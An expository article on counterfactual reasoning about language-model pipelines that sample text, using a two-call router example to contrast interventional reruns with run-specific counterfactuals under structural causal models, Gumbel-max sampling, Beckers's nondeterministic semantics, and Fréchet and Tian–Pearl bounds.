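# Counterfactual reasoning about language-model pipelines that sample text

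## What does it mean to ask what a sampled pipeline would have produced?

A language-model pipeline is a system of linked steps that turns an input into an output. Some steps call a language model, while others search documents, run software, or act on something outside the pipeline, such as a customer database. Counterfactual reasoning about a pipeline means asking what it would have produced on one particular occasion if something had been different, such as the wording of a prompt, the choice of model, or a sentence that an early step passed to a later one. People ask such questions mostly when something has gone wrong. For example, if a support system wrongly refuses a refund, its operators may want to know whether last month's instructions would have led to the same refusal.

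Model calls usually pick words partly at random, so a pipeline can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. A run is one complete execution, including everything it produced. Executing the pipeline again after a change shows how the changed pipeline behaves, but the new run also makes new random choices. Asking what the earlier run would have produced means asking what the changed pipeline would have produced with the earlier run's random choices.

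### How a model call picks its words

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a toy support agent whose vocabulary has four entries: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification and deny the request. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for each entry, here 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

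Most systems have a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the favourite and a high one spreads it out. In the toy example, "look up the order" has probability 0.869 at T = 0.5 and only 0.453 at T = 2. Many systems also cut off the unlikely tokens before drawing: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

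The sampler then draws a token. One simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1, generates a number u in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains u. At T = 1 the first token's stretch runs from 0 to 0.637 and the second's from 0.637 to 0.839, so u = 0.5 leads to looking up the order and u = 0.7 leads to escalating the case. The number u comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and returns a sequence that looks random. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

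As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the same step therefore has two correct descriptions. The output is a random draw from a distribution if the generator's state is left open, but a function of its inputs if that state is fixed along with the model, the text, the settings and the numerical environment. All the randomness of sampling comes from the values that the generator supplies. These values are usually called noise, and counterfactual reasoning depends on keeping the noise separate from everything else.

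### From single calls to pipelines

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, use the name "compound AI systems" for language models combined with retrievers, agents, tools and orchestrators. Another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), notes that researchers often use that name interchangeably with "language model pipelines". Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, define a pipeline more narrowly as a system whose designer fixes the order of steps in advance. They distinguish it from an agent, in which the model decides during the run whether to retrieve documents, which ones, and how often. Counterfactual questions take the same form for both, so we can use "pipeline" in the wider sense here.

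Sampling a different token can have a larger effect in a pipeline than in a chatbot, where it may only change how a reply is phrased. A pipeline may parse the sampled text into an action, so a few different tokens can send a case to a human instead of looking up the order, or make a database query return pending accounts as well as active ones. The result goes into the next prompt, so two runs that first differed by a few tokens can differ more with each step.

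A router, for example, is a step that decides how to handle a question, including whether to retrieve anything. Tang and colleagues describe several designs. Some ask the model whether it already knows the answer, and one, Adaptive-RAG, trains a classifier to sort questions by whether they need no search, one search or several. A bad routing decision is hard to spot because its only visible effect is a weaker answer. Tang and colleagues observe that finding out whether the decision was wrong requires running the path not taken. In a sampled pipeline, even that does not fully settle the question, because running the other path once gives only one random sample of what it could have produced.

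A pipeline of two model calls is enough to study that gap. The first call, the router, reads a question and an instruction, then outputs either "search" or "memory". It outputs "search" with probability 0.6 under its present instruction and 0.5 under an edited one. The second call answers the question. It receives the question and the router's choice, but not the instruction. With the search results held fixed, it answers correctly with probability 0.9 after a search and 0.3 from memory. Real calls emit many tokens, but here each call makes a single draw with two possible values. In the run of interest, the pipeline used the original instruction, searched, and answered correctly.

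### Writing the pipeline as equations

The standard tool for questions of this sort is the structural causal model, or SCM. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; one function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its own exogenous inputs; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. For the router pipeline the functions are

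choice = f(question, instruction, U₁)

answer = g(question, choice, U₂)

where U₁ is the router's noise and U₂ the noise of the answering call, independent of each other. The instruction does not appear in the second equation. That omission is a substantive assumption: editing the instruction can alter the answer only by altering the choice.

Researchers have modeled real systems in this form. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) splits the generation of each token into two functions. The neural network maps the text so far to a distribution, and the sampler maps that distribution and some noise to a token. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) does the same for an entire pipeline that configures a mobile network. An operator's prompt leads to an action, the action leads to feedback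 from the mobile network, and the feedback leads to a written report. The action, the mobile network and the report each have separate noise.

An intervention on an SCM replaces one or more of its equations, often by a constant, and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution alone. Pearl's notation for setting a variable X to the value x is do(X = x). Editing the router's instruction is an intervention on the instruction, and its consequence for the answer takes one line to compute:

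P(right | do(edited instruction)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Suppose an edited pipeline answers a question correctly about 60% of the time. This is a fact about the interventional distribution, the distribution of outputs when someone makes the edit and draws new random noise for each run. Anyone with access to the pipeline can check it by running the edited version a thousand times on the same question and counting about 600 correct answers.

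### Observing, intervening and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. We can ask a question about the router pipeline at each level.

| Level | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Of the logged runs that searched, what share were right? | Counting in the logs |
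| Intervening | With the edited instruction, how often will the pipeline be right? | Fresh runs of the edited pipeline |
| Counterfactual | This run searched and was right. Would it have been right with the edited instruction? | The pipeline's equations, with the noise of this run |

The difference between observing and intervening is the difference between correlation and causation. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with two dice, where an observer learns only their sum and difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, the difference must be 0, since both dice show 1. Misreporting the sum as 2 doesn't change the dice, so the probability that the difference is 0 remains 1/6.

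Their medical example separates all three levels. In an invented population, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves the resistant patients and kills the others, and doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. The drug therefore looks excellent in the records, where 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. Of the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%. Of those who went untreated and lived, about 11% would have survived on the drug. An experiment that treats everyone gives a survival rate of 25%, which is the wrong answer for both groups. What happened to each patient is evidence about whether that patient was resistant, and the experimental average does not use this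 evidence.

Pearl's method for using such evidence has three steps. Abduction updates the probabilities of the noise given what actually happened. Action makes the change in the equations. Prediction computes the outcome from the changed equations and the updated noise. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Suppose two independent fair coins decide whether a match is struck and whether oxygen is present. An experimenter who strikes a match gets a fire half the time, because oxygen is present half the time. Now suppose there is no fire. Would striking a match have started one? The absence of fire rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, match and oxygen together. Only one of the remaining three includes oxygen, so the probability is 1/3. If the two coins always land the same way, the experimenter still gets a fire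 half the time, but the counterfactual probability drops to zero, because the absence of fire now means that there was no oxygen.

Pearl's clearest example is a bet on a fair coin. Guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so no experiment comparing the two guesses would show a difference between them. But a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

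### Why 0.60 does not answer the question about the run

Chatzi and colleagues apply the point to text with an invented dialogue. A model, asked for its favourite colour, replies that it is blue, the colour of the sea. The counterfactual question is how the reply would have continued if the model had said purple. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue, it uses new noise and may go on to thank the user for asking. To answer the question, we need a continuation in which the sampler behaves as it did the first time, which in their illustration gives purple, the colour of lavender. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) define the counterfactual distribution as the one the changed model produces when its noise is drawn from its distribution conditional on the observed text. They write that interventions alone yield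 only unrelated new samples.

To apply the three steps to the router, we first infer what we can about the noise from the observed run. The router chose "search", so U₁ took a value that leads to "search" under the original instruction. The answer was right, so U₂ took a value that leads to a right answer after a search. We then change the instruction and recompute the choice with the same U₁. If the choice is still "search", the answering call has the same question, choice and noise as before, so its answer is certain to be right, whereas the interventional calculation gave a probability of 0.9. If the choice changes to "memory", the result depends on whether a value of U₂ that gave a right answer after a search would also give one from memory. We can't simply use the rate of 0.3 here, because it averages over all values of U₂, including those ruled out by the observed right answer. Nor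 can we use the router's rate of 0.5, because it averages over values of U₁ that would have led to "memory" in the original run.

The values that should replace these numbers depend on the functions f and g themselves, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Ravfogel and colleagues note that counterfactual questions require the exact sampling mechanism, while observational and interventional questions require only the right distributions.

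Published work does not always separate the two questions. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests whether an agent's stated reasoning drives its answers. It replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point with newly sampled steps, and labels the result a "counterfactual answer". In the terms above, the result is a draw from an interventional distribution. Many such draws measure how much the step matters on average, which may be all an audit needs, but none of them is the answer the original run would have given. The label is disputed, since *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defends a reading in which any output the model might have given to the other prompt counts as counterfactual. Farzaneh and colleagues use the term "interventional generation" for a fresh run under the new prompt that ignores the recorded episode, and they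 treat it as a rival to their counterfactual method.

### When the two questions have one answer

The interventional and counterfactual distributions are the same when every step is deterministic. Both weight Y(u), the output that the changed equations give when the noise has the value u. The interventional distribution uses the original probability of u, and the counterfactual distribution uses its probability after abduction. Without randomness, Y(u) is the same for every u, so the weights make no difference and a single rerun is enough to answer both questions. Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example in which X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Experiments that set X and record Y, together with the ordinary frequencies of X, determine every counterfactual about the pair.

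The router pipeline becomes deterministic if both calls always take their most probable option, setting aside numerical differences between servers, which can still alter the output. This is called greedy decoding, and many interfaces offer it as temperature zero. Under the original instruction, the router searches because that option has probability 0.6, and the answer is right. Under the edited instruction, the two options tie at 0.5. Greedy programs break ties by a fixed rule, typically choosing the option that comes first in the vocabulary. The answer is right if the rule picks "search" and wrong if it picks "memory", because the most probable answer from memory is a wrong one, with probability 0.7. In both cases, the rerun always matches the counterfactual.

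Users cannot always control a model's sampling settings. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message returned for any temperature except 1.

Even if some steps are deterministic, rerunning the whole pipeline may not show what the observed run would have produced. Suppose a third step in the router pipeline pastes the answer into a fixed template, and someone edits the template. The observed run would have produced the same correct answer in the new template, but a fresh run may answer from memory instead and paste in a wrong answer.

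## Is there a fact about what would have been sampled?

We reused the noise from the observed run to work out what the router pipeline would have done with the edited instruction. This assumes that each call has noise that determines what it would have output under the other instruction. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has such noise, partly because they describe sampling in three different ways.

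### Three readings of a sampled model

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. include the noise in the model as a variable, so with the same noise, the model would have given exactly one reply to each alternative prompt. The probabilities do not determine the sampling function, so both groups have to choose one. They choose Gumbel-max, which adds random noise to every token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Chatzi et al. favor it because the new text tends to stay close to the original. Ravfogel et al. grant that other choices are possible, but defend theirs because it is simple and has a precedent in psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choices as noisy comparisons.

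A second reading takes the program literally. Anyone with the code and the state of its pseudo-random generator could compute what the program would have done with another prompt. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers accepts that such facts exist but thinks they are rarely the ones we want. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock, and someone ran it on a Tuesday. What it would have written with a different prompt may change if we also suppose that it ran on a Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the question. A literal answer is therefore useful only for that exact implementation.

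Beckers prefers an idealized reading, in which the token is a random variable with the probabilities that the network computes, and how the machine draws it is an implementation detail. He points out that computer scientists usually define the meaning of a probabilistic program in the same way, by its distributions. The result is a nondeterministic causal model, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes, or parents. The model has no separate noise variable for the sampler, so the observed run does not determine what the language model would have replied to a different prompt.

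### Why a single model can simply be run again

On the idealized reading, Beckers defends what he calls the simple semantics. Under this semantics, each run of a model on another prompt gives one reply that the model might have written to that prompt, and the distribution of outputs over many runs is the counterfactual distribution.

The argument rests on an update rule from earlier work by Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Suppose that in the observed run the parents of a variable X had the values pa, and X came out as x. The rule replaces the probabilities of X with new ones:

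P_new(X = x | pa) = 1

P_new(X | pa′) = P(X | pa′) for any other parent values pa′

We then make the change we are asking about and compute the outcome with the new probabilities. A variable keeps its actual value if all its parents keep theirs. If any parent changes, we draw the variable afresh from its ordinary probabilities. The idea is that we learn from the observed run what a mechanism did with one input, but nothing about what it would have done with another.

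Pearl's example of a bet on a coin toss shows how the rule differs from rerunning everything. The player's guess doesn't affect the toss, so the rule keeps the toss as it was, even if the coin is truly random, and gives the same answer as Pearl.

Each token in a language model's reply depends on all the text before it, including the entire prompt, so changing one word of the prompt changes a parent of every token. No token automatically keeps its observed value, and the model samples every token from its ordinary probabilities, as in a fresh run. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* states this result as Theorem 2.

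The same reasoning applies to a change partway through a reply. In Chatzi and colleagues' favourite-colour example, every token after "purple" has that word among its causal parents. On Beckers's reading, a continuation that thanks the user for asking is therefore as legitimate as the one about lavender.

The theorem covers only prompts that differ from the original. For an unchanged prompt, the rule gives the observed reply with certainty, while a rerun could easily give another. Beckers considers this property, called consistency, essential, and criticizes a rival theory by Fausto Barbero for lacking it. But it makes the rule very sensitive to small edits. Adding one space to the prompt lowers the probability of the observed reply from 1 to its ordinary sampling probability, which is close to zero for a long reply.

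### Why a rerun can fail for a pipeline

In a pipeline, some steps may never see the text that we change. In the router pipeline, the edited instruction goes to the router but not to the answering call. The router therefore chooses afresh, with probability 0.5 for each option. If the choice is "search", the answering call has the same input as in the observed run, and the rule keeps the observed right answer. If the choice is "memory", its input is new, and it is right with the ordinary probability of 0.3. The probability that this run would have been right is

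0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

and a fresh run of the edited pipeline is right with probability 0.60. The figure of 0.65 is a calculation from Beckers's definition, and not a result that he published. The gap comes from the 10% of searches that end in a wrong answer. A rerun can be unlucky in this way, but the observed run had already searched and answered correctly.

So the simple semantics fails here under the same rule that supports it for a single model. Beckers expects the same for Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many pipelines resemble these more than a single reply, because a step often passes on only one word or a few documents. If the answering call also received the instruction, the edit would change its input in every case and the result would return to 0.60. Developers can tell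 which situation applies by checking what input each step receives.

The result also depends on how finely we divide the pipeline. If we treat the two calls as one step from instruction to answer, the edit changes that step's input and the rule gives 0.60. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) restricts its theory to causally complete models, which omit nothing that would help predict an outcome once we know its parents. The one-step description seems to fail this test because it omits the router's choice, which affects the answer.

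We can infer more from the observed run when the noise is explicit, as in the sampler that lays the probabilities end to end and picks a point u between 0 and 1. The router searched, so its u was below 0.6, and five-sixths of those values are also below 0.5 and would still lead to a search. The answer was right after a search, so the answering call's u was below 0.9, and a third of those values are below 0.3 and would also give a right answer from memory. The probability that the run would have been right is therefore 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/3, or about 0.89. If someone had saved the two values of u, we could determine with certainty whether the answer would have been right.

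These two approaches are closer mathematically than they look. Beckers proves that his rule gives the same probabilities as an SCM in which every step has an independent noise value for each possible input. One value determines the router's response to the original instruction, and another determines its response to the edited one. The observed run provides evidence only about the first value, so the probability is again 0.65. A program that computed its random numbers from a scrambled version of each step's full input would behave almost this way. The one-number sampler instead uses the same u for every input, so its response to one instruction is evidence about how it would have responded to the other.

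### The older dispute about chance

Philosophers argued about chancy counterfactuals long before anyone sampled text from a language model. In the best-known theory, David Lewis compares possible worlds by how similar they are to ours. As Schwarz explains in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, leaving aside impossible suppositions, "if A were the case, then C" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Take a fair coin that nobody tossed. Worlds where it is tossed and lands heads seem just as similar to ours as worlds where it lands tails. If so, neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true.

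Lewis accepted this and rejected conditional excluded middle, the principle that one of the two statements must be true. He also discussed an event that had an 88% chance of happening with its cause and a 3% chance without it. He thought it was a mistake to say there is a 97% probability that, without the cause, the event would not have happened, because this assumes a hidden fact about which way things would have gone.

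Beckers builds on the same objection. In his example, a patient dies without receiving a treatment that works only sometimes. A deterministic SCM has to contain a noise value that determines whether the treatment would have saved her. In his own model, she might have recovered with treatment or might still have died.

Hájek takes a stricter view in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, with the slogan "chanciness undermines wouldiness". He uses a story by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about two people who argue over a stolen coin. If the thief took it after the toss but before anyone looked, one of them is right about how it landed. If the thief took it before the toss, they are arguing about how it would have landed, and Hájek thinks both are wrong, because saying "it would have landed heads" denies that the toss was a matter of chance.

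He argues that high probabilities do not help either. Suppose a coin's 0.999999 probability of landing heads were enough to say that it would land heads if tossed. We would have to say the same of each of 100 million tosses, and so conclude that all of them would land heads, which has a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Similarly, if a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.999 at each of 500 positions, the chance that a reply contains only those tokens is about 0.61. We therefore cannot find out what a model would have written by taking the most likely token each time.

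This leaves very few true statements about what would have happened. Lewis revised his theory to try to keep ordinary ones, such as "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", true in a chancy world. *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) argues that the revision fails, and Williams (2007) offers a different account of which worlds are closest. Hájek has since proposed dropping similarity altogether. In a talk, *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals* (2025), he suggested that a counterfactual is true only if its outcome had a conditional chance of 1 shortly beforehand. On this test, it is false that the router pipeline would have been right with the edited instruction, and also false that it would have been wrong.

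Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which make counterfactuals true even though nobody can observe them. Hájek rejects these facts in *contra counterfactism*. Such facts would play the same role as the noise in a structural causal model (SCM), but they differ from a sampler's noise, which is a number in a computer's memory that an engineer can save.

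Statisticians had a similar argument. In "Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals" (2000), Philip Dawid objected that assuming a unique outcome for a treatment nobody gave presupposes determinism. He and Stephen Senn later wrote, in a paper Beckers quotes, that such outcomes make sense only on "a fully Laplacean view of the universe", where the present state fixes the entire future. Pearl holds that probabilities reflect our ignorance of unmeasured causes, so we can always make a model deterministic by adding noise variables.

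Beckers argues that Pearl is wrong about this even if the world is deterministic. Suppose a die shows six, and we describe the throw only by whether it was a six. To say what the die would have shown if it had not shown six, we would need a second variable that picks one of the other five faces even when the die shows six, and a die showing six has no such property. Vague questions about pipelines have the same problem. For example, "What would the answer have been if the retriever had returned a different document?" has no single answer, even with all the noise saved, because it does not specify which document.

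There was more agreement about what to do once a model includes every relevant cause. Beckers reports that Dawid briefly suggested treating the outcomes under different treatments as independent. James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defended counterfactuals in a reply published alongside Dawid's paper, made the same assumption in their version for chancy outcomes. Assuming independence gives 0.65 for the router.

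Beckers's two formulations differ on whether an alternative that never happened has one definite outcome. Let p be the probability that the treatment works, and consider the claim that the patient would have recovered if treated and would not have recovered if treated. The formulation with one noise value per input gives this claim probability 0. The 2024 version gives it probability p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is one half, because it draws an outcome independently for each supposition. Beckers leaves open which version is better. Both give the same answers to questions about a single change, including every question asked about the router so far.

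### Is stability only a useful bias?

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can change only to an alternative whose probability rose relative to that of the observed outcome. Beckers regards this as a bias that suits some purposes and not others. It helps if we want to compare two texts that differ as little as possible, but it makes it harder to find a small edit that would have changed a decision, because it favours the decision already made. He also shows how to impose stability without a noise variable, by taking the ordinary probabilities for the new input, removing the outcomes that stability excludes, and rescaling the rest.

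He imagines a variable with 1,000 equally likely values and a change of input that leaves the probabilities the same. If the observed value was 1, stability implies that it would certainly still have been 1, whereas the simple semantics gives this a probability of one in a thousand.

Defenders of explicit noise can answer that Beckers's own rule supports them here. In Chatzi and colleagues' equations, the sampler receives only a list of probabilities, not the prompt. If we add this list to the graph between the input and the outcome, it becomes the outcome's only parent. The change to the input doesn't alter the list, so the outcome keeps its value without any added bias. Adding the list also limits Theorem 2 to tokens whose probabilities change. This matters little in practice, because almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly, but it means the example does not show that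 stability is an extra assumption.

A better test is an edit that makes a small shift, such as raising the router's probability of searching from 0.60 to 0.61. By Beckers's rule, a run that searched without the edit would have answered from memory with probability 0.39 under the edit, even though the edit made searching more likely. Stability rules this out. Beckers could reply that the edit did not cause the switch, and that a new draw came out differently. He cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a person spins and fires a gun with either six or seven chambers. Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two outcomes as independent because what happens with one gun gives no information about the other.

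Unlike the two guns, the router uses the same generator whichever instruction it receives. With the one-number sampler, any u below 0.60 is also below 0.61, so every run that searched at the 0.60 threshold would also have searched at 0.61, provided the program had reached the same point in its sequence of random numbers. Stability therefore describes how this program works, but it need not describe every program, because the same sampler can violate stability when there are more than two options.

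Beckers has a stronger case against Gumbel-max itself. In an example he takes from other researchers, the observed outcome had probability 0.4 and two alternatives had 0.3 each. After a change, the observed outcome is impossible and the alternatives have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Stability allows either alternative, so it is no reason to adjust these probabilities. Gumbel-max nevertheless changes them to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers objects that nothing in the observation justifies the difference.

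If nobody knows how the outcome was sampled, he is right, and the difference comes from the researcher's choice of model. But if the program really uses Gumbel-max, the 0.65 is a fact about the program. Of the noise values that produce the observed outcome, weighted by probability, 65% lead to the second alternative after the change. This is the case for Chatzi and colleagues, who build the sampler into the system and save the generator's state at each token. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text alone, so if the text came from a different sampler, their answer depends on their assumption about how it was sampled.

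Beckers also objects that installing a new sampler changes the model under study. The objection is fair for runs recorded with the old sampler, because the new one cannot show what their noise would have produced. It does not apply to later runs, which use the new sampler.

Beckers agrees with Pearl's method wherever the noise variables stand for something real, and he names computer programs as systems for which we can have a causally complete model. By that standard, a causal model that leaves out the random number generator is incomplete, because the generator's state affects which token comes next. He answers that people normally ignore the generator. That is reasonable when the question is how a language model tends to behave, but it is harder to accept when an operator asks about one run and has the generator's state on file.

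Most users of commercial models cannot see or save that state. They can still apply Beckers's rule to a pipeline if they have a log of each step's input and output. They keep the recorded output of any step whose input would have been the same, and rerun the other steps.

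## When is one run's counterfactual identified, and when only a distribution?

In the observed run, the router pipeline searched and answered correctly. The chance that it would also have been right with the edited instruction is 0.65 under Beckers's rule and about 0.89 under the one-number sampler. Both calculations use the same four probabilities: 0.6 for a search under the original instruction, 0.5 for a search under the edited one, 0.9 for a right answer after a search, and 0.3 for a right answer from memory. A million more runs would let us estimate these probabilities to about three decimal places, but would not help us choose between 0.65 and 0.89.

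A quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions leave it only one possible value. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives a formal test, taken from Pearl, which requires the quantity to have the same value in any two structural causal models that produce the same distribution of data. Two models that produce the same distribution but give the quantity different values are therefore enough to show that it is not identified.

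### Two routers that no experiment can tell apart

Two hypothetical router programs each draw a number u between 0 and 1. Under the original instruction, both search when u is below 0.6. Under the edited instruction, the first program searches when u is below 0.5, and the second searches when u is 0.5 or above. Both search in 60% of runs with the original instruction and 50% with the edited one, so we can't tell them apart from any number of fresh runs.

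In the first program, the one-number sampler, five-sixths of the runs that searched would still search after the edit. In the second, only the one-sixth with u between 0.5 and 0.6 would.

The programs differ in how they pair the outcome under one instruction with the outcome under the other. Let a be the probability that the same noise leads to a search under both instructions. The other three cells of the table follow from a and the totals.

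| | Edited: search | Edited: memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: search | a | 0.6 − a | 0.6 |
| Original: memory | 0.5 − a | a − 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Experiments measure the totals but not a, because an ordinary run uses only one instruction. A coupling is a way of filling in the cells that matches the totals. No cell can be negative, so a is between 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing a by 0.6 gives the probability that a run that searched would still have searched under the other instruction. This probability is between 1/6 and 5/6, and our two programs give those two extremes.

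The same reasoning works for any two events with probabilities p and q, and gives what mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which two models fit the same trial results but imply opposite counterfactuals. Half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In the other, it reverses every patient's outcome, so anyone who recovers with it would have died without it, and vice versa. If a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Pearl's bet on a coin works like the second model.

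The causal hierarchy theorem shows that this kind of disagreement is normal. Informally, for almost any SCM, complete knowledge of one level of Pearl's hierarchy leaves some questions at the next level open. For example, even if we knew the result of every possible experiment, another model would match those results but give different answers to some counterfactual questions. "Almost any" means that if we picked a model at random from any smooth distribution over models with the same observable variables, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.

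The router table shows how the proof works at the top level. If we move a small amount of probability from each of the two cells where the router makes the same choice twice to the two cells where its choice changes, the totals stay the same. Every experiment therefore gives the same result as before, but a is smaller. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a similar change is possible in almost any model where the variables have some probabilistic relationship. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a related theorem with a topological definition of "almost any".

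Engineers do not pick their pipelines at random, and a pipeline with greedy decoding at every step is one of the exceptions. Counterfactual questions may still be answerable, but the theorem implies that we need some knowledge beyond experimental results, such as how the sampler works.

A more powerful learning method would not remove this need. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that SCMs built from neural networks can represent every counterfactual of any SCM whose variables have finitely many values. They also prove that training such a network to match data from one level almost never guarantees correct answers at a higher level. A neural simulator could reproduce all of the router pipeline's frequencies and still give 1/6 where the real program gives 5/6. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem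 in simulated robotics, where two models can produce all the same visible movements but attribute one of those movements to different hidden friction or contact.

### Bounds for the observed run

We can treat the answering call like the router. It is right with probability 0.9 after a search and 0.3 from memory, so the same noise gives a right answer both ways with probability between 0.2 and 0.3. If a call was right after a search, the probability that it would also have been right from memory is therefore between 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 and 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

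Let s be the probability that the observed run would still have searched, and m the probability that its answering call would also have been right from memory. A run that still searches is certain to be right, so the probability that this run would have been right with the edited instruction is

s + (1 − s) × m

This increases with both s and m, so we get the extremes by taking the lowest values together and the highest values together:

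lowest: 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/9 ≈ 0.352

highest: 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.889

The calculation assumes that the two calls have independent noise. If they shared noise, the right answer would also be evidence about the router's u, and we could not combine the two ranges like this.

Beckers's 0.65 is inside the range, and the one-number sampler gives its upper end. A small change to that sampler moves the answering call from the top of its own range to the bottom. Suppose the program sorts the options so that the more probable one comes first. After a search, "right" comes first and occupies 0 to 0.9. From memory, "wrong" comes first and occupies 0 to 0.7, which leaves 0.7 to 1 for "right". The answer is right in both cases only when u is between 0.7 and 0.9, so m is 2/9 instead of 1/3.

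With more than two options, the order in which the sampler lists them affects the counterfactual, even if the program never changes that order. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible values, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 before a change and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after it. The observed value was the second, so u was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the sampler lists the values in numerical order, the same u gives the third value after the change. If it lists the fourth value before the third, u gives the fourth. Both orders produce the correct frequencies, so no data could show which one the sampler used.

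### The average effect and the runs that change

The original pipeline is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the edited one with probability 0.60, so the edit lowers accuracy by six percentage points on average. This average effect is identified, and anyone can measure it by running both versions many times.

The share of runs whose outcome would change is a different quantity. Perhaps 6% of runs would go from right to wrong, and none from wrong to right. Or perhaps 40% would go from right to wrong and 34% from wrong to right, which also gives a net loss of six points. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability of being right under both instructions is between 0.26 and 0.60. The share that changes is

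0.66 + 0.60 − 2 × P(right under both)

which is between 0.06 and 0.74. A developer who sees accuracy fall by six points cannot tell from the two totals whether the edit affects one run in seventeen or three in four.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds for three quantities of this kind. If we treat the original instruction as the cause and a right answer as the effect, their definitions are as follows:

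- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to a run that used the original instruction and was right. It is the probability that the run would have been wrong with the edited instruction.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to a run that used the edited instruction and was wrong. It is the probability that the run would have been right with the original.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) applies to all runs. It is the probability that a run would be right with the original instruction and wrong with the edited one.

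Let p₁ be the probability of a right answer with the original instruction and p₀ the probability with the edited one. Then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

If nothing influences both the choice of instruction and the answer, dividing these limits by p₁ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds on PS. For our pipeline, PNS is between 0.06 and 0.40, PN between 0.09 and 0.61, and PS between 0.15 and 1. After an update, operators often want to know whether the old instruction would have avoided a particular failure. PS is the chance that it would have, and the totals show only that this chance is at least 15%.

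The condition about the choice of instruction holds if developers run both versions on the same question. It can fail in production logs, for example if operators used the edited instruction mainly for hard questions. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine logs with experiments. For PN, the lower bound is the larger of 0 and

[P(right) − P(right | do(edited))] / P(original and right)

and the upper bound is the smaller of 1 and

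[P(wrong | do(edited)) − P(edited and wrong)] / P(original and right)

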